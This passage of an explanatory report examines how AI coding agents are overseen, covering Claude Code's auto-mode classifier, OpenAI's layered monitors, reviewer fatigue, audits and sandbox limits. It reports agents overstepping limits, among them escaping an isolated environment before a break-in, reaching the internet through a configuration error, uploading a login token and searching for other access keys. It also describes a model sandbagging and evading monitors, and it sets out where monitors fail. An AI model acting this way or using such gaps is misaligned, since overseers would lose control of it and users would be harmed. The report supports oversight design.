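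Lack of understanding best explains the failures of people who tried to check the code but chose the wrong test, or who saw the wrong result and didn't recognise it. They account for up to 33 of the 43 failures in *Looks Fine to Me*. The number could be lower, because some of the 23 who made only general checks may not have wanted to spend more time. The same explanation fits the biology laboratory's shifted labels and the developer who couldn't judge Go code. All of these people needed to know what could go wrong and what evidence would reveal it, and a break would not have helped them.

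Incentives matter most where people could check an agent's work but decide not to. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. One said that accepting work unread was a matter of discipline, not awareness. Others did it under time pressure or when little depended on the result. Developers who start a session with permission checks bypassed are usually making a similar choice. This can be reasonable for a prototype, but a developer with a deadline may do the same on a live system. Passi and Singh warn that users who have to supervise agents without enough authority or resources may be blamed for failures that others helped to cause. The risk of blame is probably a weak incentive to check, because blame comes only after a rare failure, while the user benefits from finished work immediately.

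The early misses in the trial are the hardest to classify. Anthropic considered the commands clearly dangerous, and the testers had not yet answered many prompts, which points to a lack of incentive or a habit from earlier work. But if many testers couldn't read shell commands, the problem was understanding. A repeat of the trial could offer some testers a bonus for each dangerous command they refused, with a deduction for refusing harmless ones, and show others a plain-language description of what each command would do. If the bonus led testers to catch more dangerous commands and the description didn't, they could recognise the danger but had seen no reason to look for it.

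## Automated monitors as the first reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial, while human testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode uses a model monitor, an AI model or classifier that checks an agent's actions and blocks or flags some of them. A monitor can check thousands of actions at any hour without tiring, so people only have to review the ones it flags. Whether people can rely on it depends on how much it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

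### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions go ahead unchecked. Edits to files inside the project, which the developer can review and reverse later, also go ahead unchecked. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. Of the five tool calls the agent made to repair auth.ts, only the two test runs would go to the classifier. A developer's own permission rules can exempt further actions, but auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would allow almost any command.

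The classifier is itself a Claude model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively for a harmful action. It doesn't read the results of tool calls either, since an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without the explanations and results, the classifier can't tell, for example, whether an agent trying to cancel a job by its number looked the number up or invented it.

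The classifier first gives only a yes or no answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. It compares the action with more than 20 block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. The rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and changing other people's work. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

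In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the job might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control.

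After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the restriction. It usually does so or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead. Users can't approve certain actions in auto mode, such as sending secrets outside the company. They have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

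Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Anthropic has published four miss rates for auto mode, each for a different kind of danger:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
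|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the trial with human testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff had authorised | 17% |
| 1,000 computer-generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7%, down from 12% |

The 52 real actions are the closest to everyday failures, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

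In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Teaching the classifier more about dangerous commands wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

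The synthetic attacks came from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo showed Anthropic some attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. The overall miss rate of 7% is less informative, because it also includes the attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns against applying the figure to real work, where agents rarely behave so maliciously.

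In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81% of the dangerous actions. They attribute this rate to the workload, which differed from the everyday traffic that Anthropic had tested. A company therefore can't assume that any published rate will apply to its own agents.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could make agents do things such as leak data. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models even with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to prevent, and the result is better evidence about the agents than about the monitor.

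### The comparison with manual approval

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This difference alone does not show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

The percentages describe flagged sessions only, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions it flagged in each mode. Invented figures show how this could produce the whole difference:

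| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged sessions without serious harm | 300 | 800 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

If the safety systems flagged every harmful session, both modes caused serious harm in 20 out of 10,000 sessions. In that case, auto mode looks better only because more of its sessions without serious harm triggered a flag. This could happen if auto mode sessions ran longer and so contained more suspicious-looking actions. Longer sessions could also bias the comparison against auto mode, because they give an agent more chances to do harm.

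Users also chose their own mode. If many of them, like the engineer at Gusto, approve actions by hand only where a mistake would be serious, manually approved sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval makes each task safer. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning the mode for similar tasks and counting harm in all sessions, including unflagged ones.

### Why most alerts are false

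Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor with a hit rate of 89% catches 89 of them. Assuming a false alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. About one in 113 of its 10,088 alerts is real.

At five minutes each, a person would need 21 working weeks to review them all, and alarm fatigue would probably set in long before the end.

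Anthropic's published false alarm rate is lower, at 0.4%. It comes from 10,000 tool calls made in the work of the company's own staff. The example then changes as follows:

| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 89 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.4% (published) | 89 | 4,000 | 2.2% |

The second row combines results from two tests, since the 89% comes from the trial's obvious commands. It is still a useful estimate of the workload, which depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. If the monitor caught all 100 dangerous actions, it would raise only 11 more alerts.

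Auto mode's false alarm rate is as low as 0.4% because its classifier checks an action a second time before blocking it. The quick first check alone has a false alarm rate of 8.5%, which would produce about 85,000 false alerts in the example. The second check would remove about 81,000 of them, but it also raises the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. At those rates, about ten more of the 100 dangerous actions would get through.

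Auto mode can handle 4,000 false alarms because it sends them to the agent, which tries another approach. People step in only after repeated blocks. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take 5,000 harmless actions on average before it reached 20 blocks, and three blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance. A return to manual approval therefore probably means the agent keeps trying something forbidden or the rules don't suit the project, although an agent that retries a similar harmless action after a block could also reach the limit.

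About 10% of sessions at Gusto include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at the published false alarm rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would also have a 10% chance of at least one block, so false alarms alone could account for the figure. Someone has to check the blocked actions to know whether the blocks are useful.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

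OpenAI's internal monitor reviews what an agent has done while the agent keeps working. In March 2026, the company described how it used the monitor on its staff's coding agents. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, and read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. Over five months, it checked tens of millions of trajectories (the full records of agents' work) and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. People reviewed more serious cases within 30 minutes.

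A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read closely. At most about one trajectory in 10,000 triggered a moderate alert, so the monitor's false alarm rate must have been extremely low, but its hit rate can't be inferred from the number of alerts. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported themselves, and more. This result is reassuring, but the test wasn't demanding, because employees can report only what they notice.

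The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. Coverage is the share of activity a monitor examines, so a monitor with full coverage can still miss most of the dangerous actions. The 99.9% figure also excluded a large part of the company's agent activity, including the research evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI has since expanded the system. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of automated checks followed by human response. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, OpenAI now monitors every evaluation, every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all other work with tools. It also monitors all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and most work by other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

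NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the layers work:

- Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the agent's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
- An AI reviewer examines the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use.
- If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads more of the history and can run code to check the evidence.
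- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

Adding layers can greatly reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. Suppose a second monitor, also with a hit rate of 89% and a false alarm rate of 1%, reviewed the 10,088 alerts in the earlier example. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, it would pass on 79 true alerts and 100 false ones, and miss 10 dangerous actions that the first monitor had caught. People would then have 179 alerts to read, and 44% of them would be real.

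The probes could also miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. If the reviewer found three serious problems in that sample, the probes would probably have missed about 60 in total. Activity from reinforcement learning on the most advanced models and from internal use of Codex goes straight to the reviewer.

For this work, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent that takes six actions a minute can take 180 actions between checks that far apart, so such a monitor is suited to catching harm that develops over hours, not to preventing the sudden deletion of a database.

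In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

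When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this replay. The September case is stronger evidence that the system can catch an escape quickly, although one success doesn't show how often it fails.

### Shared blind spots

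Both companies monitor agents with models they built themselves. If the agent and monitor learned from similar data, both may mistake the same harmful action for a safe one. A monitor might even decide not to report another copy of the same model. In the example with two monitors, the second would be much less useful if it tended to miss the same dangers as the first and confirm the same false alarms.

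Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, which prevents the agent from persuading it but doesn't help if both models misunderstand a command for the same reason. OpenAI mainly uses its most powerful models as monitors, but one of its researchers has said that several monitors, including older models, check each trajectory. The activation probes add a different kind of evidence because they don't depend on how a model interprets the text. A monitor from another company might be more independent still, though it could have been trained on much of the same public material.

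People can also miss the same things as a monitor. In Anthropic's trial, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands and blocked the other 937. Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, compared with 137 of those it blocked.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught and 5% of those it missed, probably because some commands were harder for both to recognise. Letting either a tester or auto mode stop a command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0%, with auto mode alone, to 89.6%. Reviewers who know the project better might raise it further, especially when the classifier's mistake is about what the user meant to allow.

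### Reasoning may become less informative

OpenAI's monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This can be far more effective than examining only actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this advantage may be fragile and urged companies to consider how their development decisions affect it.

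When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models in the model's documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means how much evidence of a model's misbehaviour appears in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors flagging it, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks.

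OpenAI replies that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

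That last result is hard to interpret because, if the flags depended partly on Astra's reasoning, some of the drop could have come from reasoning that revealed less. OpenAI's tests in browsers and workplace software are better evidence because they measure what models do, and Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive actions in them. Still, a company that relies on reasoning to find out why an agent acted will have less information.

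Training can also affect the reasoning itself. OpenAI found that some of its training had accidentally rewarded models partly for their chain of thought, which might teach them to write reasoning that the grader will score highly. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability.

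According to Fortune (2026), some safety experts worry more that other companies will take Astra's method further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more processing without written reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

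This problem doesn't directly affect auto mode because its classifier doesn't read the agent's reasoning. The classifier can block a harmful command even if the agent conceals its purpose. But the purpose of a series of harmless-looking commands may be clear only from the reasoning, so Anthropic describes the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the share varies widely. A company that spends $1 million running agents would spend about $200,000 more monitoring them. This gives it a reason not to monitor work that seems low-risk, as OpenAI's research evaluations may once have seemed.

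Both companies save money by using cheap checks to select which actions get expensive ones. Auto mode's classifier produces only one token, a unit of text, for each action it clears immediately. Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier. OpenAI has extended monitoring to all tool use by customers' Astra agents, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

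A monitor's cost grows with the number of agents, as the cost of human review does, but a company can add computing power faster than it can train reviewers. False alarms also interrupt work. OpenAI made the first monitor for its long-running model deliberately cautious, then had to adjust it to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening it.

### What people still do

People have to tell a monitor what to protect. By default, auto mode's classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, so a company has to list any other servers, storage or services its agents may use. The company can also add its own block rules. The classifier can't infer from a command which folders are irreplaceable, so somebody who knows has to write a rule to protect them or block the agent's access to them.

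Someone also has to judge the alerts that automated checks can't resolve. OpenAI's staff decided in June to let the run continue, and a more accurate monitor would not have corrected that decision. OpenAI is now defining which behaviour requires escalation and who may stop the activity. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if the people alerted don't respond, whereas in June the agents would have kept running.

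The monitor needs regular tests with actions known to be dangerous. These should include old cases, since the improved version of auto mode missed some attacks that the earlier version had caught. Test results also may not hold when the agent changes. Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, so a hit rate measured on Sol's reasoning could be too high for Astra.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This advice makes sense only if users review more carefully than the testers in Anthropic's trial did.

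## What limited human attention can cover

A reviewer who works six hours a day can handle 360 prompts at one minute each, or 36 at ten minutes each. Automated monitors can keep most actions off the reviewer's list, but someone still has to decide how many actions the reviewer should see and which ones.

### When more escalations catch less

An escalation is an action or case that a system passes to a person for a decision. More escalations let a person see more of what an agent does. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that they make the agent safer only up to a point, because each one uses up some of the attention that the reviewer needs for the next.

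Turan tests the idea in a simulation. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity, a set number of reviews. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but its chance of catching one is 50% at the fiftieth review and 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards.

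The actions come from a list of 125 that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score, and every action that reached a certain threshold went to the reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through unseen, while a low one wears out the reviewer. The best setting lay in between:

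| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The experiment had no human reviewers. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so a company can't use the 64% figure to decide how much to escalate when almost everything its agents do is harmless.

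An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious filter escalated 88% of harmless actions, and after 50 harmless actions the reviewer was tired enough to approve the malicious one 40% of the time. With a filter that escalated 26%, the attacker's success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions, though the attacker eventually succeeded against both filters by adding more. The zero success rate implies that the second filter always escalated the malicious action, but a less cautious filter is more likely to miss it.

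A filter that escalates fewer actions has to escalate the right ones, and people may disagree about which those are. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. They agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than the simulated reviewers, but a company that hasn't decided how much risk it accepts can expect its reviewers to apply different standards.

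Hit rates measured on people also suggest that a short list can be better than a long one. The share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops is:

share stopped = share escalated × average hit rate

In Anthropic's trial, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose that a reviewer catches 17% in the first 25 escalations and 5% in the rest, which averages 6.5% over 200. Suppose also that a monitor puts the most suspicious actions at the top of the list, so that 20 escalations already contain most of the dangerous ones:

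| Escalations | Share of all dangerous actions among them (assumed) | Average hit rate | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 200 | 95% | 6.5% | 6% |

The short list is better as long as it contains more than about 36% of the dangerous actions. If the monitor flags a smaller share, the reviewer should see all 200. A reviewer who never tired would stop about 16% of the dangerous actions with the long list.

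In both rows at least nine out of ten dangerous actions get through, so a shorter list isn't enough by itself, but it does leave more time for each decision. A reviewer with an hour has three minutes for each of 20 escalations, which is enough to open the script that a command would run, but only 18 seconds for each of 200.

### Choosing by consequence

A company can also select actions for human review by how bad a mistake would be, and send reviewers only the irreversible ones. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emails sent to customers. At that rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have 8,000 irreversible ones to review. Spending a minute on each would take about 133 hours, or about 22 people reviewing for six hours each. Reviewing all million actions would take nearly 2,800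 people.

Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and would gain from looser rules, but the staffing figures support its argument. The figures don't rule out requiring approval for the 0.8%.

Each of the 22 reviewers would still get more than 360 prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands after their fiftieth prompt, and most of each reviewer's daily prompts would come after that point. If the reviewers' company exempted routine cases from review, such as order confirmations that follow a fixed template, they could spend several minutes on each of the rest.

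The 0.8% is also uncertain. Claude looked at one tool call at a time, so it couldn't see harm from a combination of calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where developers can easily restore earlier versions of their files. Agents that handle payments or customer service probably take irreversible actions more often.

Small sorting errors have large effects when irreversible actions are so rare. If the sorting software wrongly marks 1% of the reversible actions as irreversible, it adds 9,920 actions to the queue, more than doubling it. If it also overlooks 10% of the irreversible ones, 800 a day go ahead without review. With both errors, the company would need about 48 reviewers instead of 22.

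Even a careful reader can find it hard to say what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tools into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Effect of the action | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| None, as when the agent only reads a file | Act freely |
| The agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
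| A further step can put things right at a limited, known cost | Ask, or act within a budget approved in advance |
| Recovery needs a person or an outside process, or the action changes who has access | Ask every time |
| Nobody can reverse it, as when the agent discloses a secret | Never act without explicit authorisation |

They applied these classes to 536 tools and, for 481, could compare their label with the one implied by the tool's built-in hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The labels differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the difference decided whether the agent would have to ask. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and matched the original label for only 75. Neither comparison shows which label is right.

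The disagreement arises partly because the same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

Sorting single actions also overlooks harm that comes from a sequence. Waghmare and Sufi therefore added a rule for outgoing data. Once an agent has read any data in a session, it must ask before using a tool that could send data to an unapproved destination. They applied several rules to recorded runs from two public tests of agents, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action:

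| Rule for asking | Attack actions held for approval | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only for highly severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| For any action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| By the five classes, with the rule for outgoing data | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The first rule eliminated more than 40% of the prompts, but the agent could have carried out 20 of the 29 attack actions without asking anyone. The last rule covered 11 more attacks than the second with only nine more prompts. It covered all 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A replay can't show whether a person would have refused the action.

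Some companies already use simpler rules to single out actions by their consequences. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, according to Vorwerck. Engineers at Nuro block recursive deletes, commands that erase a folder and everything in it. These rules are easy to understand, and nobody has to judge each message or delete command to know whether they apply.

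### Reviewing plans and finished work

A reviewer can oversee more work by judging it in larger pieces. If a task takes 50 actions and 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a person who checks the plan, the result and each irreversible action has an average of 2.4 things to review instead of 50. However, a plan or a finished change takes longer to read than a command.

Plans are worth reading because many failures start early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering difficult test questions, back to the first mistake that led to the failure. Half of these mistakes came in the first 18% of the run. In 37 runs, the agents made the mistake when defining the task or deciding what to do next. Someone who read the plan might have noticed some of these, although agents can also change their plans midway. In the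 other 58, they made it when carrying out the work, interpreting results or checking them.

In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the agents' mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who read the record halfway through might have acted on it. The percentages are uncertain because Claude did the tracing and Wang and colleagues had no second annotator to compare it with, but they are still a reason to add a review in the middle of long tasks.

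If a person checks only the plan and the result, the agent may do something irreversible in between. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that receive new instructions while they work, suggests restructuring tasks to postpone irreversible steps. An agent that has to notify 200 customers could write all 200 emails before sending any, so that a person can look through them first. The reviewer gets one batch instead of 200 separate prompts and can spot an email that differs from the others.

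### Random audits

Auditors can check a random sample of the actions that nobody reviewed in advance. Let *p* be the share of actions that are bad, *h* the reviewer's hit rate and *n* the number of actions in the sample. For each action, the probability that it is bad and the reviewer recognises it is *ph*, so:

chance of finding at least one bad action = 1 − (1 − *ph*)ⁿ

If one action in 10,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer who checks 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer with the 13.6% hit rate of Anthropic's testers would have about a 34% chance, and would need to check about 220,000 actions to reach 95%. At a minute per action, the work would grow from 500 hours to almost 3,700.

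Auditors may well do better than the testers, because they can see what happened after an action and no agent is waiting for their answer. A company can check this by secretly adding known bad actions to the sample and measuring the share the auditors catch. It also needs that figure to interpret the auditors' findings.

Suppose that auditors find three bad actions in a sample of 30,000. If they recognise every bad action, the best estimate of the rate is one in 10,000, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. If they recognise only 13.6%, the testers' hit rate, the best estimate is about 22 bad actions in the sample, a rate about seven times as high. If the auditors found none, they could conclude only that the rate was below about one in 10,000 if they recognise every bad action, or below about seven in 10,000 if they recognise 13.6%.

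Audits can also reveal patterns, so a handful of failures can improve the checks on every later action. Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour that contains the kind of case an audit might find, though the cases weren't randomly sampled. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic traced all three to agents taking more initiative than the user intended, and tuned auto mode's classifier to catch such behaviour.

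An audit that checks a sample of past actions can't prevent the harms it finds, and it misses most of the others. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions a day include 100 harmful ones. A sample of 30,000 contains about three of them, so auditors never see the other 97. A company can find more by sampling heavily from unfamiliar tools or recently updated agents, but it then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate.

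Some of the sample should be whole tasks, because an auditor who sees only a request to share a folder won't know what the folder contains. But actions in the same task tend to go wrong together, so 600 tasks of 50 actions each give a less precise estimate than 30,000 actions drawn separately.

Auditors can check people's approvals as well as agents' actions. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before a failure gets through. Checking a sample of approved prompts could reveal the overload sooner. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent's overseers not be the people who benefit when its work goes ahead. This separation is easier to arrange for audits than for approval prompts, which usually go to the person who wants the task finished.

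### Limits that work without a watching person

When harm happens too quickly for anyone to stop it, protection has to work without human intervention. Anthropic describes this as supervising what an agent can do rather than what it does.

The simplest protection is to withhold access, because an agent can't leak credentials that never enter its sandbox (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code runs in the company's cloud without ever holding the user's real GitHub login. The agent sends its changes to a separate program, which checks, for example, that they are going to the right branch before it adds the login.

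But an agent needs some permissions to do its work, and it can misuse those or look for others. In a case from Anthropic's log, an agent that failed to log in began searching settings files for different access keys. Turan points out that requiring an agent to ask permission works only if every route to its tools passes through the check.

In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84%, because the agent could run commands inside the sandbox without asking. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have eight, and a person could give each of them more time. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both the files an agent can use and the network addresses it can reach, because an agent with open network access could send out a secret file, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

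The drawbacks are that somebody has to configure each new capability and that any permitted connection could give an agent a way out. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures along permitted network routes. Similarly, OpenAI had provided its agents with a service for installing software, and they used it to exchange messages before the attack on Hugging Face.

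**Rate and spending limits.** These restrict how much harm can build up before someone notices:

greatest loss = amount allowed per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

An agent limited to spending $100 an hour can waste at most $800 during an eight-hour night. US rules require brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to automatically block orders that exceed preset limits. Knight Capital had such limits but hadn't connected them to the account where its faulty trades accumulated, so the orders kept going out. Waghmare and Sufi's class of correctable actions for AI agents allows a budget approved in advance, but their tests didn't include one.

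A spending limit doesn't help if a single action does all the damage, as when an agent publishes a password. The limit also has to cover all of a company's agents together, because 700 agents that each stay within $100 an hour can spend $70,000 an hour.

A company can delay an agent's actions to give a person or monitor time to intervene, as email programs briefly hold a message so that the sender can cancel it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that held agents' external actions in a buffer until it had validated them, which reduced irreversible mistakes.

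The delay is useless if nobody checks the action before the delay ends. It also suits some tasks badly. An agent negotiating with a supplier can't hold back its first email until it has written the last, because it needs the supplier's replies to write the later ones.

Claude Code can roll back files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but Anthropic warns that its snapshots don't cover changes made through shell commands. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit also erased everything that someone else had added since. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's change if the edits were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

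Returning the agent itself to an earlier point often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, but that in 56 the problem was a plan or policy the restored agent would have followed again. They also cite research in which restored agents could repeat payments they had already made. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27, and ways to reverse effects outside the system in even fewer.

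In auto mode, Claude Code ends an unattended run after repeated blocks, but an unauthorised action may get through before then. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on real unauthorised actions. If each miss is independent, an agent that attempts three such actions has a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

A sudden stop can also cause harm, for example if an agent has charged customers but not yet placed their orders. So whoever sets the limit has to decide how the agent or another program should leave the work in a safe state.

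### Matching oversight to the action

A company can choose among these measures by asking whether anyone can reverse an action, how quickly it does harm and how often agents take it. In the table, "fast" means the harm is complete before a person could respond, and "slow" means it builds up over hours or days. An action is "rare" if the available reviewers could examine every case carefully. Nobody has tested these pairings of actions and measures as a set.

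| Kind of action | Example | Oversight that can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, fast, common | Editing files in a project | Automated tests and snapshots, then human review of the finished change |
| Reversible, fast, rare | Deleting a database that has a tested backup | Restricted permissions, human approval if an outage would be costly, and a practised recovery |
| Reversible, slow, common | Changing prices in an online shop | Random audits, frequent enough to find errors while they are cheap to correct |
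| Reversible, slow, rare | Changing the formula behind a monthly report | Human review of the plan and the first results |
| Irreversible, fast, common | Sending routine emails to customers | Fixed templates, rate limits and a model monitor that holds unusual messages for a person, with audits to find patterns |
| Irreversible, fast, rare | Publishing a confidential document | A technical block, or approval by a person who has the time and knowledge to judge it |
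| Irreversible, slow, common | Buying small amounts of advertising | A spending limit across all agents, and a person who checks the running total |
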